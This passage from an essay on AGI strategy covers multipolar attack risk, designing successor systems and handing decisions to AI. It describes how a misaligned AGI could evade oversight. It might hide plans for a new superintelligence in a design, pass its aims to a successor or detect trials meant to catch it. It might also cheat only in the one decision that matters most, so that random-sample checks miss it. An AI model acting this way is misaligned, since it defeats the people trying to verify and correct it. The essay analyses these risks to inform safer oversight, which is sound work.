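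Those are good questions, and Critch concedes that the example lacks detail. But a piecemeal process, unlike a single act, lets people see how the first pieces work before they add the rest.

### If nobody acts

Holding back is also dangerous. In *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?*, Seth Herd supposes that developers succeed in making AGIs that follow orders, and that no one prevents others from acquiring them. More and more people would then command an AGI that can improve itself. Herd compares their situation to a prisoner's dilemma played only once, in which everyone would be better off with peace but whoever attacks first probably wins.

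The risk of an attack depends heavily on the number of owners. If each has an independent 1% chance per year of ordering one, the chance that at least one owner does so in a given year is 3% with three owners, 26% with thirty and 63% with a hundred.

A commenter argues that the scenario contradicts itself. If a first attack can defeat everyone else, a well-meaning owner could use the same abilities to stop the spread, so a pivotal act can't be as hard as Herd suggests. Herd agrees that the abilities are the same but worries that the worst owner may act first, because decent people hesitate to risk mass destruction.

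Nuclear weapons are a partial counterexample. Nine countries have had them since 2006. If each had a 1% chance per year of launching a nuclear attack, the chance of getting through twenty years without one would be only about 16%. The true rate was therefore probably lower, and deterrence may be part of the reason. Deterrence would work less well if an AGI's owner could prepare in secret and win outright, as Herd assumes. So it matters a lot whether attack has such an advantage over defence, which the essay argues for but can't establish.

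Herd ends up hoping that the first people to control AGIs will see the danger, declare a worldwide moratorium, enforce it with as little violence as possible, and share the benefits widely. A few governments would have to do this together, so it is closer to Critch's process than to a company acting alone.

This rules out a decisive act by the company alone. It could contribute to a joint act, but only with evidence of alignment from trials that a patient misaligned system would have failed, a plan divided into parts that governments can check and reverse, and proof of the threat from sources other than the AGI. Even excellent results from the earlier uses would meet only some of these requirements, because they can't give the company the authority to act for everybody else.

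Many of the imagined decisive acts involve building something the AGI designed, which most writers on the subject place late or exclude. *AGI Ruin* mostly assumes nanotechnology, meaning machines built on the scale of molecules. Having a second AI check the design might not make it safe to build. Yudkowsky suggests that the designer could hide plans in it for a new superintelligence that would reward both AIs. Barstad, who put such machinery at the dangerous end of his scale, prefers many steps in software before anyone runs an experiment that the AGI devised. If the company builds anything of this kind, it should use only parts that its engineers understand and can test one at a time, and it should not build a machine that only the AGI understands.

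### Designing a successor

In the company's calculations, designing the next AI system was the final step and carried most of the risk. A misaligned AGI could deliberately pass on its aims through the code, the training data or the scores it gives the successor during training. It could also pass them on unintentionally, since a successor trained on thousands of its answers may pick up the habits and aims behind them, including some that nobody has noticed.

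An aligned designer doesn't guarantee an aligned successor either, because it faces the same problem its human developers faced. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky argues that many alignment problems won't appear until systems reach a dangerous level of ability, and that a rapid gain in ability may bring several of them at once. The designer may therefore be honestly mistaken in thinking that its method works.

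For this reason the company has to verify the successor separately. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the designer is misaligned, and that a misaligned designer has a 95% chance of producing a misaligned successor. Suppose also that an aligned designer has a 15% chance of producing one by mistake. The successor then has a 23% chance of being misaligned. Evidence that lowered the designer's chance of being misaligned from 10% to 2% would lower the successor's only to about 17%. A separate trial that caught half of misaligned successors and passed every aligned one would lower it to 13% for a successor that passed.

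Such a trial is harder to devise for the successor than it was for the designer, because the company has watched the designer through months of limited use and the successor has no history. The successor may also detect trials that fooled the designer, and the designer may have described those trials in the successor's training data. The company cannot write a specification and demand a proof that the successor meets it, because nobody can state precisely what it means for a system to share human aims. The company can check that the training program does what its description says, but this does not show whether the training produces good aims.

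OpenAI met a mild version of the problem when GPT-6.1 Astra turned out to be less aligned than its predecessor.

Small chances of failure accumulate when each system builds the next. If an aligned system has a 5% chance of producing a misaligned successor, and misaligned systems never produce aligned ones, then after five generations the chance of misalignment is 23%, and after ten it is 40%. Fast progress makes this worse, because people have less time to examine each generation before it starts on the next.

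Developers have already begun to give this work to their systems. Anthropic reported that Claude's share of the company's AI research has risen. This suggests that designing a successor may never begin on a particular date, though it doesn't show that any system designs its successor alone. A gate that opens when "the AGI designs the next system" is useless if the AGI's share grows by a few points every month.

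The company should therefore divide the work. The AGI could write parts of the training program that reviewer programs can check. People would choose the training data, another developer's AI would grade the results, and staff would record everything in the successor that came from the AGI. People should still set the successor's aims and decide whether to release it. Before any of this work begins, earlier uses of the AGI must have produced an interpretability tool that finds hidden aims in systems it wasn't built for, and evidence that the company's trials still work on a more capable system.

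The company could also stop at its present AGI. Carlsmith considers it plausible that many fast copies of a system only somewhat more capable than people could provide much of what people want from superintelligence, probably at less risk. If so, the final step's 20 points of risk would bring much less extra benefit than they seem to.

### Handing over decisions

In the discussion below Arbital's entry on task-directed AGI, Paul Christiano objects that keeping people in charge of every decision becomes impractical as AI systems do more. People may need AI advice to make a decision, and the advising systems need decisions from people in turn, so the human effort could grow exponentially. He suggests a system that consults a person in a small fraction of cases and otherwise predicts what the person would have said.

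Christiano expects the resulting mistakes to be ordinary ones, because a system with even a rough understanding of people won't predict that they would order their own deaths. The reply in the discussion is that a powerful search for plans might find one that would kill people but that they would approve by mistake, in which case the system would have predicted their approval correctly.

Occasional checks are also weak against a rare, serious betrayal. Suppose the company's AGI makes 10,000 decisions a day and staff can properly examine 100 of them, chosen at random. If it cheats in ten decisions a day, they will catch it about once every ten days. If it cheats only once, in the decision that matters most, they have a 99% chance of missing it. They would do better to examine every decision that could cause great harm and sample the rest.

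Staff can hand over control to the AGI without meaning to. An engineer who approves 500 of its recommendations a day, and has never had reason to refuse one, is no longer really checking them. The company should count this as handing over, even if its procedures still require human approval.

Several writers have proposed conditions for relying on AI judgement. *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, also by Carlsmith, discusses "epistemic bootstrapping", in which people use what they can already verify to extend what they can verify. They can verify either a system's output or the process that produced it. Carlsmith doubts that a superintelligence must care intrinsically about what people would want after long reflection. He puts more weight on having a system that answers questions honestly and being able to permit or block other AI actions based on its answers.

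This makes honesty the critical condition, but the company can test it only on questions whose answers people can eventually check. For the rest, the company would have to assume that the system is equally honest. Bowkis and colleagues doubted that the leading training methods can yet make AI systems reliable on work that is so hard to check.

Barrett and colleagues' tests of understanding apply to the people who approve a system. The tests make more sense for the choice to hand over a whole class of decisions than for each decision in it. Taken strictly, they seem to rule out handing over, since someone who can explain and challenge every decision hasn't handed those decisions over. A grid manager needn't follow each of the AGI's maintenance schedules, but should be able to say what harm the worst schedule could do, how anyone would notice that harm, and how the engineers would take back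 control.

Some people reject any permanent handover. A reader of Herd's essay gives four reasons:

- If people give an AI the wrong values and can't change them afterwards, nobody can repair the mistake.
- Large changes have consequences that no one foresees, as the industrial revolution led to climate change.
- People don't agree on which values are right.
- If conscious AI systems count morally and can be happy at lower cost than people, an AI that maximised happiness might replace humanity with them.

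Another reader hopes to reduce these dangers with an artificial conscience that developers would test extensively and that would let people shut the system down. This partly answers the first reason but does little about the third, because somebody still has to decide what the conscience contains. Yudkowsky thinks that giving a sovereign exactly the right values is far beyond what anyone could achieve on the first attempt. Carlsmith regards letting AI systems take over, even benignly, as close to a last resort.

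The opposite worry is that people will misuse an AGI that obeys them. Arbital notes that users of a task-directed AGI are tempted to misuse it for as long as they use it, while with a sovereign the temptation exists mainly during development. Herd would eventually like to see a sovereign with good values, before somebody vicious gains control of an obedient AGI. Permanent human control is less reassuring to anyone who expects human rulers to misuse such a system. Letting outsiders block the company's requests guards against this and requires much less trust in the AGI than giving it the final say.

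Handing over decisions to the AGI is most defensible when it covers one class of decisions at a time, lasts for a fixed period, and staff still practise doing the work themselves. Throughout, people should decide whether the AGI is aligned, how much access it should have, and whether to renew its permissions. In MIRI's sequence, a permanent transfer would come up only in the long period of deliberation, when no rival is forcing people to hurry.
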